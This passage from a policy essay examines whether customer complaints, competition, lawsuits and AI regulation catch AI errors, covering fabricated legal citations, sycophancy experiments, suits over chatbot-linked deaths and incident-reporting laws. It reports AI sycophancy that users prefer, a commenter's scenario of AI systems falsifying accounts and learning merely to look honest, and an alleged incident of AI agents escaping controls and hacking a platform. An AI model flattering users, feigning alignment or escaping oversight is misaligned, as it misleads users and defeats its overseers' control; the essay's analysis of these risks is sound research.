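Coding help falls mostly towards the left of the table and personal advice mostly towards the right. Whether an error is noticed also depends on the user. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute, but someone fighting an eviction without a lawyer may not know they can do this.

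Customers are good at finding visible faults, including ones that companies miss. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to have. Google had seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. The public found both problems quickly.

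Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the legal tasks that would change the profession most are the hardest to evaluate. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to evaluate because it has clear right answers. Preparing a court filing is harder to evaluate because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. If the same pattern holds in other fields, the objection is weaker, because customers will be worst at spotting errors in the work for which AI is most valuable.

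### Invented cases in court

A fabricated court citation should be the easiest legal error to catch, because anyone can check whether a case exists and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to do so.

In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers representing a client against an airline filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the two lawyers supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) recalled assuming, "naively", that the story would keep lawyers from making the same mistake.

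Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few cases in which the use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. Social Science Space describes the database's growth during 2025 as an explosion. It had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

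The number of cases per quarter now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. He also doubts the problem was ever very large, saying there aren't that many cases "all things considered".

Some of the fall may disappear as older decisions are added to the database. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases in the 10 October version, so Charlotin had added 150 by 23 November. Only 117 cases in the database dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from before October. British figures also suggest a rise rather than a fall. Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by early September, and Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake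 Citations Tracker* reached 100 eight weeks later. That could reflect more cases or a more thorough search.

Still, the third quarter would need another 86 cases to match the first, and the newest models hardly ever invent references, as Queen's list of quirks showed. This fault is probably disappearing, about three years after a judge first made it notorious, which supports the objection.

Other businesses and charities helped by making the fault easier to find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records and flags the ones it can't match. Charlotin has also built an automatic checker. A visible fault can create demand for ways to detect it even if the company responsible does nothing.

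### Why punished errors continue

The mistake has persisted for three years, even though it takes a minute to check and can end up in a newspaper. One reason is that most of the people making it are new to court. In Vaquill's count of 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves. Someone who goes to court once in a lifetime has no professional reputation to protect and little chance to learn from the first mistake.

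Lawyers face both complaints and competition, yet American entries involving them rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Above the Law's *The Real Error Is Human* (2025) attributes the errors to some lawyers' old habit of filing documents without reading them, whether a machine or a junior colleague prepared them.

The fines may also be too small to change that habit. Among American lawyers who had to pay something, the median amount was $3,000, though the largest was more than $110,000. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes three hours, which the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 an hour. Suppose also that one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case, and that courts catch half of those. The expected fine for not checking is then

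1/20 × 1/2 × $3,000 = $75

while checking costs $900. A lawyer who cared only about fines wouldn't check. Most lawyers presumably care more about their clients and their names, and some courts have gone well beyond fines. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months.

Exposing an error doesn't always stop the behaviour. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which opposing counsel found that a brief cited six nonexistent cases. The side that filed it called these formatting errors and cited more fake cases. In its reply brief, it admitted "a serious error" but included still more, bringing the total to 23 fake citations.

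These complaints also rarely reach the company that made the model. Courts sensibly hold the person who signed the filing responsible, but they often don't establish which product produced the error. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Without the product's name, its developer has nothing to investigate and other customers don't know which product to avoid. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people caught had most often used chatbots. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which paid specialist legal research systems that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

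None of this shows that the models failed to improve. The database counts cases, and nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers use AI for twice as many filings and it makes half as many errors in each, the number of cases stays the same.

Scientific papers show how much opposing lawyers help to expose false citations. A reference to a non-existent work is as easy to look up in a paper as in a court filing, but a paper has no opponent who gains by checking. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. A conservative estimate put the number of references to non-existent works at 146,932 in 2025 alone, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Courts can also order a lawyer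 who files false citations to pay the people who find them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his.

So Nelson's scale leaves out whether anyone has a reason to check for a fault. If nobody does, a fault that anyone could check can last as long as one that nobody can see. Courts might lose some of their advantage if both sides hand the checking to similar models. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports one dispute in which both sides had used AI to argue, though the judge noticed.

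### After the fake cases

As invented cases become rarer, lawyers are finding errors that take longer to check. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) recounts that the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. Hicks describes what it takes to catch each kind of error. A lookup tool will expose a fake case, but someone has to read a real case carefully to see that it doesn't support the point. Finding out whether a court has since overturned it requires a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with each decision. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice that a brief drops a strong argument or concedes a point it should have fought.

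Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which the strongest models still made mistakes of the last kind. A client who lost because of one would have no way to know, since he would see a well-written brief citing real cases and a judge who disagreed with it.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose brief attributed invented quotations to real cases. When he found out, he deleted the quotation marks but didn't correct the brief's false claims about those cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 people to use AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

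The plain errors are gone and the subtle ones remain, roughly as Wentworth would predict. But the subtle errors may have been there all along, overlooked because others were more embarrassing. Counting invented cases can't show whether subtle errors are increasing. Harvey's tests could, if it ran them on successive models, and it has a commercial reason to do so because it sells legal AI and benefits from showing where general-purpose models fail. Competition can therefore reveal some errors that customers would never notice, provided a competitor knows how to measure them and does well in the comparison.

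### When customers like the fault

It helps the objection that customers would be angry to learn of any of these errors, but they may be pleased to learn of sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people.

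Cheng's team first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of live chat. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table compares people who got the sycophantic model with people who got the critical one.

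| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Willingness to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | up 62% | down 28% | up 0.64 points | up 0.83 points |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | up 43% | down 21% | up 0.90 points | up 0.96 points |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | up 25% | down 10% | up 0.46 points | up 0.61 points |

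In letters to the other person in the quarrel, three quarters of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received agreement. People also trusted the sycophantic model more, and often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". They wanted an outside opinion and believed they had got one. The model's advice is therefore a credence good in Darby and Karni's sense, and buyers are more satisfied with it when it is defective.

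Two easy remedies did not work. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their ratings of it but not its influence on them. Changing the reply's tone did not significantly affect how people judged the quarrel or rated the reply's quality, so a company probably can't make honest criticism as popular as agreement just by phrasing it more warmly.

The results have limits. The study compared flattering responses only with disapproving ones, so people may have been penalizing criticism as much as rewarding agreement. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and some of the people the model supported may have been in the right. Cheng's team measured attitudes immediately after a single conversation about a fairly minor conflict, but people might lose patience with a flattering model after six months, as they sometimes do with human flatterers.

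But if users continue to prefer flattery, a company that replaced a flattering model with an honest one would see its ratings fall and its complaints rise. A manager who treated ratings and complaints as measures of quality would conclude that the honest model was faulty.

Competition could make matters worse. Suppose an honest chatbot keeps 90% of its users each month and a flattering one keeps 92%. After two years, the honest chatbot has 8% of its original users left and the flattering one has 13.5%, or about 70% more. These rates are invented, and a higher score for "would use again" doesn't translate directly into more customers. Even so, a business could easily miss such a small difference in any one month, but would find its effect after two years hard to ignore.

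Something like this happened with GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users protested that OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Many said they missed its warmth. They may not have been asking for flattery, since they had also lost a familiar writing style and GPT-5 had technical problems at launch. The people who protested online were also a small and unusual fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. But the protests still gave OpenAI a clear commercial reason to keep GPT-4o available, even if nobody saw them as a request for worse advice.

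Four months earlier, users had mocked the same model for flattering them too much, and OpenAI had withdrawn that update. The two episodes suggest that people like flattery unless they recognise it. If so, complaints limit sycophancy to about the level where it becomes embarrassing, and companies have little commercial reason to reduce it much further.

Companies have done more to reduce sycophancy than Cheng and colleagues' argument suggests. Their paper concludes that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because developers have little incentive to reduce something that keeps users coming back. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked to reduce it and published the results. They may have done so out of conscience, for fear of scandal or lawsuits, or because business customers want a model that tells them when their code is wrong. The last would be a market force, and a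 helpful one if a model that learns to contradict programmers also becomes readier to contradict people about their marriages, which is an open question.

### Who pays when an AI misbehaves?

When an AI gives a user bad advice about a quarrel, the person who suffers most may be the one the user never apologizes to. That person isn't the AI company's customer and has probably never seen the conversation. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

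Two commenters on an essay about AI takeover, written by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, argued about how common such costs will be. The pessimist compared AI to climate change, where decades of solid evidence have not produced an adequate response. The optimist replied that climate change is hard to deal with because the emitters bear almost none of the cost. Using a misaligned AI seemed to the optimist more like employing a very misaligned person, keeping shoddy accounts or cutting corners on an engineering project, all of which endanger the business itself. Companies take serious and expensive steps to avoid these problems. The optimist therefore expected businesses to act once misalignment hurt their profits, and saw plenty of opportunity for that to happen between laboratory demonstrations and the end of the world. But the optimist was quite unsure, and granted that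 the pessimist would be right if nearly all the costs fell on others.

The pessimist answered with a story about accounting fraud. Some AI systems begin to falsify accounts. Their owners find that punishing the behaviour in training makes it stop, and governments make this training compulsory. Recorded failures fall. A few people object that the systems have only learned to look honest, but each business wants its own fraud problem to go away and would gain little by finding out why it arose. Meanwhile, AI takes over more of the economy. The pessimist compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each prescription solves one person's immediate problem but adds to bacterial resistance, which harms everyone.

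In the pessimist's version, the systems scheme by pretending to be aligned, and eventually they turn on people. The pessimist admitted that this story works only if hiding a problem is easier than solving it. Without scheming, there is no reason to expect a sudden betrayal. But the comparison with antibiotics still holds up well, because bacteria don't scheme either. Antibiotics kill the susceptible bacteria and the resistant ones multiply, much as retraining can remove the errors that people notice and leave the rest. Resistance is a grave and growing problem, though so far it has made medicine worse without destroying it.

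The optimist's comparison with employees also works better for some faults than others. Employers are quick to catch a clerk who steals from the till, but they have often been much slower to catch a salesman who sells pensioners insurance they don't need, because his victims are outside the firm and his sales figures look excellent. Approval gaming is usually closer to the salesman's fault. In El and Zou's experiment, for example, the model's sales pitches became slightly less truthful as it was trained to win customers.

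A rough rule shows when self-interest is enough. A company gains by repairing a fault if

cost of repair < total harm × share that falls on the company × share of that which it traces to the fault

Suppose a customer-service model gives misleading answers that cost people $10 million a year. The company bears a fifth of this cost, $2 million, through refunds and lost business, but traces only half of that, $1 million, to the model. It will therefore pay up to $1 million a year to fix the problem. If a repair costs $2 million a year, society would gain $8 million a year overall, but the company would expect to lose $1 million.

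For a firm that uses AI to write its own payroll software, both shares may be close to one, and the optimist is right. For invented references in scientific papers, both shares are nearer zero. An author who leaves one in usually suffers no consequences, while the mistake passes to later researchers and to AI models trained on the literature, so the pessimist's comparison to antibiotics seems to fit better here.

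Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction between industries. In transport, people can easily trace harm to the product that caused it, so a poor safety record hurts a company. Harm from social media is harder to trace, and social media companies have felt much less pressure. An unhappy teenager may have spent too long on an app, but may also have slept badly, changed schools or fallen out with a friend.

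The ignition switch shows that complaints don't always expose an error, even in the transport business. GM's customers knew that their cars stalled, but for years hardly anyone connected the stalling with air bags that failed to open. A company comes under pressure when someone connects the harm to its product, and how likely that is with AI will vary between uses, even for a single model. If a payroll program fails, the firm can find out within days which model wrote it. But if a chatbot assures a man that he is right in a quarrel with his brother, and the brother stops speaking to him, the man can think of many other explanations and is unlikely to blame the chatbot.

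## Can liability and regulation catch what customers miss?

Courts can make an AI company pay for harm to people who were never its customers, and regulators can look for faults that no customer has reported. Defenders of the objection can therefore reply that the law will deal with errors that complaints and competition don't fix. This reply is fairly convincing for obvious injuries but less so for slow or thinly spread harm, because a lawsuit needs a victim who knows what hurt them, and the new AI laws mostly require companies to report disasters.

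### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who sues over a product must normally show that it had a defect and that the defect caused them an injury the law recognises. In principle they don't have to prove that the maker was careless, which is called strict liability.

Suppose a man with chest pain asks a chatbot what is wrong. It warmly and confidently tells him that he has indigestion. He gives the answer a thumbs-up, goes to bed and has a heart attack.

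He first has to prove a defect. Under American law, a manufacturing defect means that one item differs from its design, which would be hard to prove here because the chatbot did roughly what its training made likely. He would have a better chance arguing that the design itself was defective. Courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits, given the alternatives. The thumbs-up would not defeat his claim, because both tests concern the product's safety, not whether he liked the answer. But the company's lawyers might use thousands of similar ratings to argue that customers got what they expected.

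A safer design is harder to identify when the product is an AI model than when it is a ladder. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) cites Amodei's admission that nobody knows, at a precise level, why a model chooses some words over others. A plaintiff therefore can't point to a faulty line of code, but can point to the training. For example, OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training in April 2025 and restored the older version within days. That older version is evidence that a safer design was available.

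He could also claim that the company failed to warn him. Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they make mistakes, and in Florida, for instance, a claimant who ignored the label or already knew the risk can't blame a poor warning. Yet in Cheng's experiments, telling people that advice came from an AI did not reduce its influence on them, so such a notice may protect the company more than the user.

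A heart attack clearly counts as an injury, but a bad pension decision usually doesn't, because American courts generally reject product liability claims for purely financial loss. Someone who has only come to believe something false, or fallen out with his brother, has no claim.

The man must then show that the chatbot more likely than not caused his heart attack. Suppose that a million people like him ask the chatbot for advice, and that its reassurance raises their risk of a heart attack from 10% to 15%. There will be 150,000 heart attacks, of which the chatbot caused 50,000. But each victim's chance of being one of the 50,000 is only one in three, so on these statistics alone all 150,000 would lose. If R is the risk with the product divided by the risk without it, then

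chance that the product caused a given injury = (R − 1)/R

The chance that a product caused a given user's illness exceeds one half only when the product more than doubles the risk. A Californian study found 59% higher odds of serious heart disease on Vioxx, which implies a chance of about 37% that the drug caused a given user's disease.

Unlike Vioxx patients, chatbot users have a transcript. If it shows that the man was about to call an ambulance until the chatbot reassured him, he hardly needs statistics to prove that the chatbot contributed to his harm. The law therefore works well when a single conversation did great damage, but poorly when millions of conversations are each slightly biased.

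### What the courts have decided

The first major ruling came in a case about Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025.

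The judge ruled that, in this case, the app was a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks and characters with human mannerisms, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". The judge also declined, for the time being, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. Because the judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the death.

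Liability for approval gaming could depend heavily on whether courts treat it as a matter of design or of ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom pickers who had relied on an encyclopedia and needed liver transplants after eating what they picked. The court held that the information in a book is not a product. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine looks similar to that encyclopedia. But a general habit of flattery, learned from the training signal the company chose, looks more like design, and plaintiffs' lawyers have good reason to describe it that way.

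Garcia's complaint also gives an example of how people miss a cause. She says her son's therapist did not know about the app and blamed his troubles on social media.

In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle before a jury heard the case, and the court dismissed it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court left 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, but did not disclose the terms. Settlements like these can compensate families and frighten other companies, but they also keep from the public much of what a trial would have revealed about the fault.

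The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. That same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In November it disputed causation, arguing that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The case had apparently not reached a verdict by early December 2026.

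Later lawsuits are directly about sycophancy. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a November 2025 suit in which the family of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, alleged that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases to be handled together. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its "sycophantic design" would affect people's mental health.

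The group had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the families will probably have to prove negligence. One of the newest claims concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update. His family alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him over three months that life was suffering. No court has tested this allegation, but if it is true, retraining had not removed the danger.

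The courts have also allowed a claim over harm to someone other than the user to continue. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. Relying on satisfied customers to complain would not have protected the mother. Her heirs have brought a separate case, described by Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*.

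Two medical lawsuits, both still unproven, most resemble the case of the man with chest pain. One claimant alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In the other, parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

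State governments can sue without waiting for an injured customer. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Eight more states followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. Their examples of harm include poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking.

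These suits fit approval gaming better than the families' suits do. A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers can often win penalties without proving how the deception hurt each consumer, so it can act on harm too small for any one person to sue over. But someone has to discover the harm first, and most of the states' examples are conspicuous, such as suicide, violence and delusions.

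The legal scholar Eric Goldman warns against reading much into early rulings. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog about Garcia's case, he thought such wins might give claimants "false hope", or that lawsuits might instead overwhelm the AI industry. Either way, the courts are slow. The Raines sued more than 15 months before December 2026, a period about two and a half times as long as the planned life of GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. A judgment will come too late to repair the model in question and can only influence later ones.

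### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI software, as a product. American courts are still debating whether it is one. The directive covers products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May made the date a day earlier). Older models stay under the 1985 rules unless a company substantially modifies them, but at the current rate of replacement most models in use will soon fall under the new rules.

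The directive makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company must then disprove it. This would help the man with chest pain if he had a revealing transcript, but probably not someone whose only evidence was a one-in-three chance.

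Under the directive, claimants can recover for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and, with exceptions for professional use, for damage to property and lost or corrupted data. Financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. Someone who chose a bad pension on a chatbot's advice therefore has no claim under the directive, but may have one under national contract or negligence law.

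The directive's introductory text also excludes information itself, such as the content of an e-book. European judges will have to decide whether a false answer is a fault in the software or merely information it delivered, which is the same problem the encyclopedia raised.

Claims for slow harm also have a deadline. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and normally loses the right to sue ten years after the product went on the market. The ten-year limit rises to 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. That is generous by legal standards, but leaded petrol was in use for longer than 25 years.

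### What counts as an incident

Incident reports could help catch these errors sooner, because a regulator can connect cases that each company sees as unrelated. How much they help depends on what companies have to report.

| Law | In force | What a company must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | reporting duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
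| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | harm from a catastrophic risk; stolen or altered model weights, or loss of control, causing death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | critical safety incidents, on a definition close to California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | a similar duty |

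California's law gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and New York's will give them 72 hours. Both laws apply to the largest developers of the most advanced models and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Slow harm from misleading answers would almost never count as a catastrophic risk in California. The term means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful supervision. Suppose that a chatbot's bad tax advice costs ten million people $200 each. The company need not report the $2 billion loss, because it didn't come from a single incident and the model did none of the listed things. OpenAI would probably not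 have to report the deaths alleged in the suits against it either, unless someone could describe the chatbot's behaviour as a loss of control.

The legislators set the threshold so high because they were worried about weapons and runaway systems. An agency that received a report of every wrong answer would also soon end up like the American road safety regulator, with one employee judging complaints in seconds.

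The European definition is broader. It covers deaths that an AI system led to "directly or indirectly", so a suicide after months of harmful conversations could qualify. A statistical pattern might also qualify, for example if a model broke equality law by giving women systematically worse advice about pay. But a company can report only the incidents it recognises, and it may not know what happened to a user after the conversation ended.

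The European Commission's other powers may matter more. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can evaluate a model without a victim or a complaint, and in principle it could test whether the model's answers change with the description of the user.

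It is uncertain whether the act will catch flattery that arose from blind selection. The code of practice that accompanies the act includes harmful manipulation among the risks companies should assess, but defines it as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. Flattery without a strategy behind it can distort beliefs just as much.

Audits are another way to look for faults in advance. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could find errors that users like. But SB 315, like California's law, concentrates on catastrophic risks, so its auditors have little reason to check whether a chatbot's pension advice was sound.

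### The case for liability

Liability is meant to make a developer pay for harm it could otherwise ignore. In the earlier example, a customer-service model did $10 million of harm a year, and the company would not pay for a $2 million repair. If people could still trace half the harm and courts made the company pay for that half, it would owe $5 million and would make the repair.

Lawsuits can also help people trace a larger share of harm to its cause. A claimant's lawyer has a strong financial reason to connect an injury with a product, and an expert working for such a lawyer finally proved that GM had changed its ignition switch. American courts can make companies hand over internal documents, so the suits against OpenAI may reveal how it weighed the thumbs-up signal against its testers' unease.

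Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability, arguing that this would give companies more incentive to prevent harm.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and that it is cheaper to run because courts act only after harm occurs. He argued that regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do or would probably escape a lawsuit. Approval gaming weakens the first argument for liability, because the company may know no better than a regulator which answers are wrong.

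### Where liability runs out

Many victims of approval gaming would never sue, because losses such as a $100 tax error are too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A class action lets thousands of people sue together, but American courts require their claims to have enough in common. People who relied on the same false tax rule might meet this test, but people whom a chatbot flattered in different ways about different quarrels probably would not.

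Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent very large harms, because the company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a fault has a one in a thousand chance of doing $5 trillion of damage, and the company is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. The company's own expected loss is only $50 million, so liability gives it a reason to spend only 1% as much.

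One response is to sue before a disaster happens. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to restrain several leading AI developers under the state's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident that July, in which hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's controls and hacked another company's platform. According to the complaint, OpenAI discovered this only days later. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that such suits would be easy to win. A slow decline in the quality of advice would be even harder to stop this way, because there would be no dramatic incident to cite.

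Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary negligence law requires too little of developers. A claimant has to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, but for many AI faults nobody yet knows a reliable one. A company that took every known precaution would pay nothing. Weil would therefore apply strict liability to the training and use of advanced AI, which would give companies a reason to discover new precautions. He would also require them to carry liability insurance.

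For disasters too large for anyone to pay for, Weil proposes punitive damages (awards beyond the victim's loss) in smaller cases that arise from the same danger. If the carelessness behind the earlier fault, with its expected cost of $5 billion, would typically cause 20 smaller accidents first, courts could add $250 million to the award in each. The company would then face the full $5 billion while it could still pay. This works only if precautions against the small accidents also reduce the large risk. Otherwise, the company could avoid the awards by preventing the small accidents and leave the larger danger in place.

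American law makes this difficult. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a rule Weil would change. The Supreme Court has held that punitive awards should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so a $250 million punitive award for a $1 million injury would probably not survive an appeal. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates of that probability differ by factors of thousands.

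Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who worked in the White House in 2025, thinks courts are the wrong institution to set standards for a general-purpose technology, because case-by-case rulings after the event are slow and unpredictable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out his alternative, in which private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

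Ball has a good point about speed, and the *Raine* case supports it. But someone who believes a flattering answer has not misused anything, so Ball's proposed protection would not obviously cover approval gaming. Certification would also help only if the certifiers tested for errors that people like.

Weil's proposal has a related problem, because it needs people to recognise small accidents, trace them to the model and sue. The suits over GPT-4o might be such cases for extreme sycophancy, since large awards would give every developer a reason to reduce milder flattery too. But if a model's advice on war or economic policy were slightly and consistently wrong, a court might have no smaller cases in which to add the damages.

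## Could errors that escape correction add up to a catastrophe?

Uncorrected errors can leave a society poorer for as long as they last, but the society can still function and change course. The errors would add up to a catastrophe only if the harm kept growing or people lost the ability to undo it.

### When harm levels off

Some harm fades without anyone finding its cause. People forget bad advice, firms replace old software, and voters change their minds. Suppose that uncaught errors add a points of harm to a society each year, and that the society repairs or outgrows a share d of the accumulated harm each year. The total rises until repairs match additions, and settles at

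a/d

If errors add 4 points of harm a year and a fifth of the total fades each year, harm levels off at 20 points. Wider use of AI would increase the harm added each year, but the total would rise only in proportion.

The outcome can be very different if harm also weakens the capacity for repair. Suppose that the share repaired falls steadily as harm builds up, and reaches zero at K points. If H is the harm at a given moment, yearly repairs are

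dH(1 − H/K)

With d = 0.2 and K = 100, repairs peak at 5 points a year when harm is at 50. The table shows the outcomes at different error rates. Its last column gives the amount of sudden extra harm, such as from a war or a financial crash, that would push the society past the point where repairs can keep up.

| Harm added each year | Level at which harm settles | Extra shock that starts runaway growth |
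|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 points | 89 points |
| 4 points | 28 points | 45 points |
| 4.9 points | 43 points | 14 points |
| 6 points | never settles | none needed |

Raising the yearly harm from 4 points to 6 turns a bearable problem into one that never stops growing, though the harm would take about 50 years to grow from zero to 100 points. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured these quantities for AI. But they suggest that critics of the objection need to show that uncaught errors weaken repair or that the harm doesn't fade, not just that there are many such errors.

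### A thousand tiny pieces

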